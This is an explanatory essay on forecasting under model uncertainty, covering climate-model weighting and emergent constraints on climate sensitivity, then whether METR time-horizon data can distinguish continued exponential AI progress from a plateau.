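Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to find out whether weighting improved their predictions, so they test the weighting on the models themselves. They pick one model and treat its simulated past as the observed record. They weight the other models by how well they match that past, use them to predict the chosen model's future, and compare the prediction with the future that model simulates. They repeat this using each model in turn as the truth.

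Knutti and colleagues used the test to choose *σ*_D. If the weighted models give a 90% range, the "true" future should fall inside it about 90% of the time. In their sea-ice example, this happened only when *σ*_D was at least 0.37. Smaller values gave more accurate predictions of each model's future ice on average, but the ranges were too narrow. A forecaster who looked only at the accuracy of the best estimate would have chosen too small a value.

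This test can be unreliable when the set includes near-copies of a model, because they make that model's projections easy to predict. When the researchers kept only one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, which would have made the ranges for the future about 20% wider. They stayed with 0.37 because they thought the stricter test might be too cautious.

With these weights, the models projected that under moderate emissions the Arctic would be almost free of ice in September by 2100, with a range from zero to about four million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to be conclusive. In the weighted models, natural variability also appeared to have caused part of the recent rapid loss of ice. Extending the observed trend, or weighting the models by that trend alone, could therefore overstate the long-term decline.

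*Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* applies the same kind of test to global temperature. It weights sixth-round models by how realistic and independent their warming trends from 1970 to 2014 are. When one of the models stands in for the real world, the method predicts that model's future warming well. Global warming is a favourable case because past and future warming are closely related across the models.

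The rehearsal can expose weights that are too aggressive, but it can't expose an error that every model shares, because the pretend truth contains the same error. A stronger test would use data up to 1990 to predict 2020, though even a success would be only one case. Knutti and colleagues explain that such a test is rarely possible because the early records are short or poor, 30 years may be too little for the trend to stand out from natural variability, and modellers have already used the later data to develop their models.

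### The first comparison of AI climate models

The AI Model Intercomparison Project applied this practice to learned weather models. It copied CMIP's atmosphere-only experiment and output format (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026, *AIMIP Phase 1*). Six groups submitted eight models, with two groups sending two versions each, so this ensemble also contains closely related models.

The machine-learned parts of every model had to learn from the same reconstruction of past weather from 1979 to 2014. The organisers kept 2015 to 2024 for testing, although one model had already used data from the first year and a half of that period. They also barred carbon dioxide as an input, because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular events, such as strong El Niños, took place. Without carbon dioxide, one model missed much of the warming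 that a similar version with it had captured.

Most of the AI models reproduced the average conditions in the record more closely than the physical model that Henn and colleagues included for comparison. This is only modest evidence in their favor, because they had trained on that record and the physical model had not. In the tests with oceans 2 or 4°C warmer everywhere, some produced extra warming over land, as expected from physics, but three implausibly produced cooler land.

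Those three models also captured the warming of 2015 to 2024 least well. Weighting the models by how well they matched that trend would have correctly given those three less weight, but weighting them by average error might not have, because the AI models generally did well on that measure. This could be a coincidence, since there were only eight models and they were related, and two that tracked the recent warming well still missed the extra warming over land.

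## How emergent constraints narrow long-range climate projections

Weighting favours models that match the past, even when the match has little to do with the projection a forecaster cares about. With an emergent constraint, researchers start from the projection and look for something measurable today that correlates with it across models. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* that the relation is "emergent" because it appears only in an ensemble. A single model gives only one data point, which is not enough to fit a line.

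### The method step by step

Suppose that climate models disagree about how much a region will warm. A researcher then:

1. notes two numbers for each model, an observable feature of today's climate, *x*, and the projected warming, *y*;
2. plots one point per model and fits a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*;
3. measures *x* in the real world and reads off the warming at that point on the line;
4. works out the error from the scatter of the models around the line and the error of the measurement.

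Say the line is *y* = 1 + 2*x*, and the real value of *x* is 1, give or take 0.2. The best estimate of the warming is 3°C. Because the slope is 2, the measurement error of 0.2 becomes an error of 0.4°C in the warming. If the models typically lie 0.3°C off the line, the total is

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5°C

If the models' projections originally had a standard deviation of 1°C, the constraint has halved the uncertainty. A perfect measurement of *x* would still leave an error of 0.3°C, because models with the right *x* differ slightly in *y*.

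The line itself is also uncertain, since an ensemble usually has only 10 to 60 models. With *N* models, a scatter of *s* around the line and a measurement error of *σ*_obs, the full formula is roughly

error variance = *s*²(1 + 1/*N* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/(*Nσ*ₓ²)) + *b*²*σ*_obs²

where *x̄* and *σ*ₓ are the average and standard deviation of *x* across the models. With 16 models, uncertainty about the line adds about 3% to the scatter if the real *x* equals the models' average, and about 15% if it is two standard deviations away. The constraint is therefore least precise when the models are most wrong about the present.

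The correlation *r* between *x* and *y* limits how much a constraint can help. Even with a perfect measurement, a fraction √(1 − *r*²) of the models' original spread remains. That fraction is 44% when *r* is 0.9 and 92% when *r* is 0.4.

### Melting snow in spring and over a century

The best-established constraint concerns the feedback in which melting snow exposes darker ground. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, compared this feedback in 17 models. Its strength depends on how much the ground's reflectivity falls for each degree of warming, and the models differed on this by a factor of three. It also depends on how much the atmosphere dampens the resulting change in sunlight reflected to space, but most models agreed on this to within 10%.

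Snow loss over the next century cannot be observed yet, so Hall and Qu examined how snow retreats each spring. For each model, they divided the drop in reflectivity over the northern continents from April to May by the warming between the two months. They then compared the result with the model's drop in reflectivity per degree of warming between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries.

The two sets of numbers matched closely, with an *r*² of 0.92 and a slope close to one. If reflectivity in a model fell by 1% per degree in spring, it also fell by about 1% per degree over the long run. They matched because snow adjusts to temperature so quickly that it makes little difference whether the warming takes a month or a century. By the formula for the remaining spread, a perfect measurement would leave 28% of the models' disagreement.

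Hall and Qu used nearly 20 years of satellite data, with each year repeating the same natural experiment. Three models were very close to the observed range, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. Hall and Qu warned that the satellites measured reflectivity in a single band of visible light, and that converting this to reflectivity across all sunlight could add an error they couldn't quantify. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite estimate were twice the true value.

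The relation has since held in the fifth and sixth rounds of the model comparison project, but the models have not improved as much as Hall and Qu hoped. Their preliminary results linked the errors to the reflectivity that each model assigns to deep snow, which seemed easy to correct. In 2020, however, Williamson and colleagues still reported a nearly threefold disagreement among the models. Forecasters can use a constraint to identify which models to distrust long before anyone corrects them.

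### Temperature swings and climate sensitivity

In *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) ignored the warming trend and studied how temperature varies around it. Past warming is a poor guide to climate sensitivity, because models with high and low sensitivity both reproduce it. The models also differ in their forcing and in how much heat their oceans absorb, and these differences offset the difference in sensitivity.

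Their theory treats the Earth as one well-mixed tank of water with heat capacity *C*. Random fluctuations *Q* heat and cool the tank, and it loses *λ* units of heat for every degree *T* above its normal temperature:

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *Q* − *λT*

If *λ* is small, the tank loses extra heat slowly, so its random swings are larger and last longer. The same small *λ* makes the tank warm more when carbon dioxide doubles, because climate sensitivity equals *F*/*λ*, where *F* is the extra heating from the doubling.

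Two statistics describe the swings. One is *σ*_T, the standard deviation of yearly temperatures, and the other is *α*, the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. If the random heating has standard deviation *σ*_Q, the equation gives

*σ*_T² = *σ*_Q²/(2*λC*)  and  −ln *α* = *λ*/*C*

Dividing the first by the second removes the heat capacity, which is fortunate, since a single tank is a crude picture of the ocean. The square root of the result is the measure of variability that Cox and colleagues used, *Ψ*:

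*Ψ* = *σ*_T/√(−ln *α*) = *σ*_Q/(√2 *λ*)

Climate sensitivity therefore equals √2(*F*/*σ*_Q)*Ψ*. No one can observe *F*/*σ*_Q directly, so Cox and colleagues used the models' average, which predicted a slope of 12.2 for sensitivity against *Ψ*. The slope they found across 16 fifth-round models was 12.1.

Anyone can check the rest with the figures in Williamson and Sansom (2019), *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, a statistical critique that refits the same data. The fitted line is

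climate sensitivity = 1.23 + 12.06*Ψ*

and the real temperature record gives a *Ψ* of 0.13, with an error of 0.016. The best estimate is therefore 2.8°C. The measurement error contributes 12.06 × 0.016 = 0.19°C and the scatter of the models 0.59°C, for a total of 0.62°C. A 66% range extends 0.95 standard deviations either way, which gives 2.2–3.4°C, the range that Cox and colleagues published. They also put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at less than 1%.

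The close match between the two slopes is less impressive than it looks. The theory makes sensitivity proportional to *Ψ*, so the line should pass through zero, but the fitted line has an intercept of 1.23°C. A line through zero with the predicted slope would give a sensitivity of only 1.6°C. The published estimate therefore depends a good deal on the models as well as on the physics of the tank.

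Cox and colleagues reported reducing the uncertainty by about 60% compared with the 1.5–4.5°C range that the IPCC then considered likely. Compared with the spread of the 16 models, the reduction was only about a third. The correlation was 0.77, which leaves 64% of the spread even before adding measurement error.

### The objections to the temperature constraint

The theory assumes random heating, but the record also contains the effects of greenhouse gases, air pollution and volcanoes. Cox and colleagues tried to remove these effects by subtracting a straight line from each 55-year stretch of the record. According to Sanderson and colleagues, who reviewed the dispute, Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018) showed in *Assumptions for emergent constraints* that the result depends somewhat on how researchers remove these effects. Cox and colleagues also tried stretches of several lengths and used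 the length that gave the narrowest range, although the best estimate barely changed.

*Climate constraint reflects forced signal* (Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2018) repeated Cox and colleagues' analysis on simulations with no outside forcing, where all variability is natural. Variability and sensitivity were still correlated, but the slope was different. Inserting the observed *Ψ* gave a 95% range of 2.6–5.4°C, compared with 1.6–4.0°C in the original analysis. The new range includes high sensitivities that the original constraint had almost ruled out.

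They also split these simulations into 137-year samples, the length of the real record. Only about 7% of the samples gave a correlation as strong as the published one, which suggests that the record is too short and that outside forcing had strengthened the relation. Using only observations from before 1963 raised the best estimate to 3.3°C. Cox and colleagues had kept one model per institution in their main analysis, and adding the six models they had left out lowered *r*² from 0.59 to 0.42.

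*Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018) responds to doubts about the single tank by deriving the same relation for two more realistic ocean models. One adds a deep layer, and the other lets heat spread gradually downwards. In both, sensitivity is very nearly proportional to *Ψ* for parameters that fit the fifth-round models. In the ocean with a deep layer, the surface responds within about four years and the deep water over about 250, so yearly swings depend almost entirely on the surface. The theory also predicts a different slope when the forcing is different, which would account for the result without outside forcing. But this defends the estimate only if the forcing in the models since 1880 is close enough to the real forcing.

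Results from newer models weakened the case for the constraint more than any of these arguments did. Sanderson and colleagues report that the relation is much weaker in the sixth round of models. Those models have a wider range of sensitivities, which should have made a real relation easier to see.

### Correlations that arise by chance

A climate model produces thousands of outputs, so some will correlate with any future quantity by chance. Williamson and Sansom illustrate this with an imaginary ensemble of 43 models, each with 10,000 random numbers as outputs. The strongest correlation between any two outputs is usually between 0.7 and 0.85. Looking for a match to one particular quantity involves far fewer comparisons, but chance correlations tend to be larger in small ensembles. With 16 models, the best of 10,000 unrelated observables would typically have a correlation of about 0.8 with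 that quantity, slightly higher than the one Cox and colleagues found.

Cox and colleagues used theory to guide their search, so their result is less likely to be due to luck. Many other constraints have weaker support. Lewis (2018), in a post on climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, describes a review of 19 proposed constraints on climate sensitivity that found only four credible. Two of those four had correlations of 0.40 and 0.38 in the fifth-round models. With correlations this weak, even a perfect measurement would leave over 90% of the spread.

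Readers of the literature can't easily tell how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded. One scientist told Williamson and Sansom that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate".

### Errors that all the models share

A relation can also hold in every model but not for the Earth. Sanderson and colleagues show how this can happen, using two extremely simple climate models. In the first, the ocean is a single layer that adjusts within a decade or two. In the second, heat also leaks into a deep layer that takes centuries to warm. They made 50 versions of each model, raised carbon dioxide steadily for 140 years, and then held it constant for another 140.

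In both climates, the warming by year 70 predicted the warming by year 140 well. It also predicted the warming by year 280 well in the one-layer climate, but much less well in the two-layer climate, because nearly all further warming there after the forcing levels off comes from the slow deep ocean, and the first 70 years provide little information about it. A measure similar to *Ψ* also predicted the warming by year 280 well in the one-layer climate, but had almost no correlation with it in the two-layer climate.

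One-layer models show strong correlations between observables and outcomes because they lack a deep ocean. With fewer parts that can vary, everything in a model depends on the same one or two numbers, so almost any observable predicts almost any outcome. A researcher who had only these models would be falsely reassured by the correlations. Sanderson and colleagues therefore regard a strong constraint as a possible sign that the models are too alike.

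Many climate models in the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5) used similar rules for how soil microbes respond to temperature. A well-known constraint on how much carbon tropical land will release as it warms may therefore do little more than calibrate a shared simplification. Several constraints on climate sensitivity rely on low clouds over the oceans, which caused most of the disagreement among CMIP5 models. In the sixth round, some models reached high sensitivities through changes in clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, which a constraint on low clouds might miss.

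Constraints that use a past trend to predict its continuation are less exposed to this problem. They work whatever mix of causes produced the trend, provided the forcing keeps rising at a similar pace. Sanderson and colleagues describe such a constraint as effectively an extrapolation, and the two-layer climate shows when it stops working.

### Constraints that contradict each other

Published constraints on climate sensitivity do not agree. Williamson and Sansom recalculated five of them, with these 66% ranges:

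| What researchers observe | Standard method | If the relation is only "likely" to hold in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 3.6–5.0°C | 2.6–6.0°C |
| How sunlight reflected by low clouds varies with temperature | 3.1–4.3°C | 2.5–4.9°C |
| Tendency towards a double rain belt in the tropics | 2.7–4.1°C | 2.3–4.5°C |
| Seasonal changes in low cloud over the oceans | 2.5–4.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C |
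| Swings in global temperature (Cox and colleagues) | 2.2–3.4°C | 1.8–3.8°C |

By the standard method, the highest and lowest ranges don't overlap. This sometimes happens with 66% ranges by chance, but Williamson and Sansom think more than chance is involved. The standard method assumes that the real world is like one more model in the ensemble, scattered around the line as the others are. If the models all lack an important process, this assumption fails and the range is too narrow.

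Their remedy is to let the real slope, starting point and scatter differ from those in the models. Researchers state how confident they are that the physical argument holds in reality, and lower confidence gives a wider range. In the last column of the table, "likely" means 66% confidence. At that level, the 95% range for the temperature constraint is 0.2 to 5.4°C, which includes nearly every value that climate scientists take seriously.

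Lowering confidence in a constraint widens its range but doesn't move the centre, so it can't correct a constraint that gives the wrong value. Williamson and Sansom also warn against averaging the five ranges or favouring the values where they overlap. Each range depends on its team's judgement about how the models relate to reality, so an average would summarise the teams' opinions.

### Testing a relation on new data

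A physical explanation for an emergent constraint doesn't rule out that the correlation arose by chance. In *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) point out that the climate is so interconnected that researchers can find at least a partial mechanism for many chance correlations. They note that several constraints weakened or vanished from one round of models to the next. They argue that researchers should test every proposed relation on data not used to find it, as is routine in machine learning.

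They recommend a different method, controlling-factor analysis, which makes such tests easier. To predict clouds, for example, researchers use one model's simulation of recent decades to learn how the clouds' effect on the Earth's heat balance varies from month to month with surface temperature and the stability of the air. They check this relationship on months they had left out. Then they apply it to the temperatures and stability that the same model projects under much higher carbon dioxide, and compare the predicted change in the clouds' effect with the change the model simulates.

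Across 52 models, the predicted and simulated cloud feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. Researchers then learn the same kind of relation from real observations, apply it to each model's projected temperatures and stability, and widen the resulting range by the errors found in the tests. This method fits the relation to hundreds of months of data from each model, compared with one data point per model for an emergent constraint, and uses no future data in the fit.

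Some tests have exposed faults in the method. When researchers used it to predict water vapour in the stratosphere, a straight-line relation did not hold under quadrupled carbon dioxide. The method worked once they predicted the logarithm of the water vapour instead, because the amount of vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature.

The method still doesn't reduce the models' disagreement about future temperatures and stability. Like the test that treats one model as the truth, it can't detect an error that all the models share.

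### What makes a constraint credible

Researchers should state the mechanism before they look at the correlation. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse recommend writing down a simple model, deriving the relation it implies, and only then checking that relation against complex models. A relation found this way is much less likely to be a coincidence than one found by searching thousands of outputs. Fixing choices such as the 55-year stretches in advance would reduce that risk further. Williamson and Sansom would not use a constraint found only by searching the data, even with a low stated confidence.

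The relation then has to hold in models that were not used to find it. The snow constraint has held, but the temperature constraint has so far done poorly. A new round of models is a useful but lenient test, because new models can carry over errors from earlier ones.

The ensemble must also be diverse enough for its spread to reflect the real uncertainty. This is the hardest condition to check, because no one has a list of the processes that every model leaves out. One partial check is whether the process that causes most of the spread also does so in a parameter ensemble. In some parameter ensembles, storm clouds or mid-level clouds caused most of the variation in climate sensitivity, which counts against relying on low clouds alone. When a constraint fails this check, Sanderson and colleagues would still use it to decide which processes modellers should represent in more varied ways, but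 not to narrow the projection.

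## Whether past scores can tell continued growth from a plateau

Forecasters who expect AI progress to continue at its present pace and those who expect it to level off mostly rely on the same data, METR's time horizons. These data rule out some of the plateaus that people have proposed, but for a mathematical reason they can't rule out a plateau that starts later.

### Why an S-curve starts out looking exponential

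Bacteria in a flask double at regular intervals while food is plentiful, then slow down as it runs out. The simplest curve with this shape is the sigmoid, or logistic curve. For a quantity *h* that grows over time *t*, it is

*h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling and *k* sets the speed. The date *t*₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. On that date the exponential term equals 1, so *h* is exactly half the ceiling.

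Long before the inflection, the exponential term is so much larger than the 1 added to it that the curve is almost a pure exponential. The gap between the curve and that exponential, as a share of the exponential, equals the share of the ceiling the curve has reached so far.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
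| 1% | 1% | 1% longer |
| 10% | 10% | 11% longer |
| 25% | 25% | 33% longer |
| 50% (the inflection) | 50% | Twice as long |
| 90% | 90% | Ten times as long |

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of two hours. If progress follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 hours, the AI is 10% below the exponential, and if the ceiling is 200 hours, it is 1% below. METR's error bars for a single model are far wider than that, so nobody could tell the two ceilings apart. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting such curves, because when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

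The last column of the table offers one test. On a sigmoid, the doubling time can only get longer, but METR's estimates have shortened from about seven months to 3.6 months. This is good evidence against a single sigmoid that covers the whole record since 2019 and is already near its ceiling, though not against one that started later or several stacked together.

### A curve that turned in June 2025

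*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct case for a plateau. It fits a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future, but this one put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

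They also fitted a model with two parts. Base ability comes mainly from training on large amounts of data. Reasoning ability comes from further training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Their equation is

time horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

where *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. In their preferred version, base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The fit put the inflection for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was levelling off just as reasoning took over, and the combination passed for an unbroken exponential. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

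Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
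| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The error measure favours the single sigmoid, which seems to fit far better. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise this very error, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Because the error is in squared minutes, recent models get almost all the weight, and the sigmoid is mostly a fit to the last few. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve that gave it one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but would add only about one squared minute to the total. A 10% miss on GPT-5 would add nearly 190.

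The bottom row of the table is another reason to give these scores little weight. A pair of exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost exactly if *γ*₂ is tiny, so it should do at least as well. It did eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on something else.

They acknowledge most of these problems, writing that the scores are not a fair comparison, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they had too few AI models to hold any back for testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are and to offer a competing hypothesis that later data could test.

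### Comparing the ceiling with later models

The later data are now available. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the date of the inflection implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures from that summer as one hour and 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and one hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve typically misses by only five minutes, so it must have been at roughly an hour and 40 minutes at the inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

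METR had already measured a model above this ceiling when Ge and colleagues published. In December 2025 it estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks, but Ge and colleagues' list of models stops just before Opus 4.5. That result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its 95% interval began at one hour and 49 minutes. The next Claude model, Opus 4.6, was harder to reconcile with the curve. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for it, and even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

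By then METR had changed its tasks and corrected an error in its calculations, so some of the rise could come from changes in measurement. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Together, the two changes moved Opus 4.5's horizon by no more than five minutes, to 293 minutes in the later figures quoted by Gregory Lewis (2026) in *General capability*. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported came from a new set of harder tasks, which would have to inflate horizons about eightfold for the result to be consistent with the ceiling.

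The June 2025 sigmoid is therefore wrong. The two-part version is harder to test, because its ceiling is higher and Ge and colleagues don't state it. The ceiling can be estimated from their curve, which stays near METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about seven hours by then. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection, and base ability, which passed its inflection in 2024, should have had little room left to grow. The ceiling would then be around 15 hours. The best public models have probably passed that too, though the estimate is crude and METR has changed the tasks.

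Neither failure is much evidence for or against a plateau at a higher level. If the true ceiling were 500 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be only about 5% below the exponential. Someone who refits a sigmoid after every release can always raise the ceiling and keep a good fit. The curve Ge and colleagues published was more useful than one refitted this way, because it was specific enough for new data to contradict it.

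### What multiplying S-curves proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that multiply each other's effects. Each of *k* technologies follows a sigmoid *σ*, and the inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance *α* of at least 2 apart:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

Before any technology has levelled off, each grows like e^*x*, so the product grows like e^(*kx*). Each time one levels off, one factor stops contributing and the growth rate drops. Between the first and last inflection points the product is roughly

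*f*(*x*) ≈ exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²)

and after the last one it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

Suppose three technologies would each double the time horizon every 12 months on their own, so that together they double it every four months. If they level off one after another, the doubling time rises to six months, then to 12, and then growth stops. A straight line fitted on a log scale during the four-month phase would match the past scores closely but overestimate later growth.

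This shows that steady growth can consist of parts that each level off. It doesn't show when growth will stop, because that depends on *k*, and nobody knows how many more technologies are coming. Ge and colleagues say this can't be determined from past scores. A forecaster has to judge from knowledge of the field whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

The theorem also omits the arrival of new technologies, which the paper's own fitted model includes. Every technology in the theorem is growing from the start, so growth can only slow down. In the fitted model, reasoning contributes nothing until o1-preview and then adds to growth, which is how the model can produce a speed-up like the one in METR's record. The timing of new technologies therefore matters as much as the levelling off of old ones.

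### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss ran a more even contest in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), where every curve used the same data and the same scoring. The analysis treats METR's tasks like exam questions. Each AI has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on the logarithm of the time people take, plus a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Ability then follows one of four paths over time:

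- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon;
- a quadratic, which means growth that keeps getting faster;
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down;
- an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

Moss scored each of the four paths by how well it should predict results left out of the fit. Across the whole dataset, the scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie, although the paths' forecasts were much further apart.

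| Path of ability | One-month time horizon (95% interval) | 125-year time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
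| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. The straight line, on which the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months sooner.

The power law could have bent downwards if that had fitted the data better, but it didn't. These results therefore show no sign of slowing, though an S-curve fits them as well as any other curve because its bend can lie just past the last data point. Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite time horizon on a definite date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information on whether such a date exists. This matters for the AI Futures Project, whose earliest forecasts depended on a curve of that kind.

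Kwa replied that Moss had left out the older models, back to GPT-2, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit those badly. When Moss added them, the scores came even closer, to within about three points of each other. With the older models included, the record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

Later measurements should help distinguish these curves. A one-month horizon before March 2028 would be surprising if the straight line is right, but expected if the quadratic is. If no model has reached one month by the middle of 2029, all three rising curves will be in doubt. But measuring a one-month horizon requires someone to build and time tasks of that length, and before the latest set, METR's longest tasks took only about 30 hours.

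METR measures the most recent models least well, though a slowdown would appear in them first. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in late 2025 only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could raise a model's time horizon noticeably. That noise could mask a real slowdown for several releases or create the appearance of one.

### Steady slopes and uneven steps

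Some of the disagreement about METR's numbers doesn't affect the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler's check from November 2026 found that doubling times were much steadier than the horizons. The horizons' confidence intervals also widened by 14% once the analysis allowed for uncertainty in human times. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, an exponential keeps its doubling time, and a sigmoid keeps its inflection date but has a higher or lower ceiling. A robust doubling time therefore supports a forecast for next year, but it isn't evidence against a plateau, because the early part of a sigmoid would give an equally robust doubling time.

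Estimates of 80% time horizons show how uncertain the levels are. METR estimated 42 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated about five minutes, after accounting for the full spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model and got roughly twice METR's figures for recent AIs. He suspected that Moss had treated experts' guesses at task times as measurements. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them. On Moss's curves, the stricter definition of 80% success delays a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months.

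Errors that differ along the scale are more serious, because they can change whether a trend looks straight or bent. The easy stretch that Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is an error of this kind. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that in their model can rise at any rate but never fall. All the AIs share one spline, so it works as a conversion table from human time to AI difficulty.

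To check that the flat stretch wasn't overfitting, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the model on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave almost the same results for the strongest AIs.

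Multiplying a task's length by the same factor therefore doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, and a steep stretch of the spline could make progress seem to stall, just as the flat stretch made it seem to leap. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows what the spline looks like beyond about 30 hours. If tasks that take people a week are unusually hard for AI, the plot could level off while the models keep improving as before. If those tasks are hardly any harder than one-day tasks, the plot could rise sharply even though the models are improving no faster. A forecaster who sees a bend in the plot in the next two years will need to check whether the spline's shape explains it before concluding anything about AI progress.

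They don't dispute that METR's plot shows exponential growth. When they plotted the ability their model assigned to each AI, without converting it to time, the result was almost identical to METR's logarithmic plot (*R*² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's method may measure general ability on these tasks well even where it doesn't measure time accurately.

### A scale without equal units

Lewis takes this argument much further, claiming that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, so none can show whether progress is exponential or levelling off. If one student gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better.

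Lewis argues that capability isn't proportional to time horizon, even though minutes are real units. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426 minutes gained in one version update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. He admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its error bars were huge, but the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 has the same problem and was measured better.

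The same results look quite different as raw scores. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen in a fairly straight line, then a steeper one after 2024, and each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis explains this by arguing that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student might answer an exam question in an hour that would take someone else weeks with the textbooks. On this view, the exponential growth in the time horizon partly reflects how human completion times increase with difficulty. He accepts that the relation between score and time horizon is a real finding, because METR measured the human times independently, but it doesn't show which scale is the right one for capability.

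A small change in definition can also change the measured pace of growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's version over the same period.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depend on an assumed logistic formula, which determines how much capability a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark represents compared with a rise from 50% to 88%. A different formula, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the scores about as well. Lewis considers this a minor issue, since the overall trend looks similar either way. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at.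 They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks.

METR's tasks have a similar join between a set of very short software tasks, which covers roughly the easiest quarter, and the longer tasks that cover most of the rest. The trend steepened at about the point where models finished the short set. Steady progress would produce that change in slope if the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Growth on both measures sped up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration if both have the same fault. Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same pattern. The join also can't explain growth since then, because the best models had already passed it.

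### Which forecasts survive

Lewis's argument doesn't undermine forecasts of how models will rank, or of whether a specific result will occur by a specific date. The forecast that next year's best model will beat this year's on most tests requires no units. Two people can agree to check whether a public model reaches a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks by June 2028 without agreeing on how much capability an hour represents.

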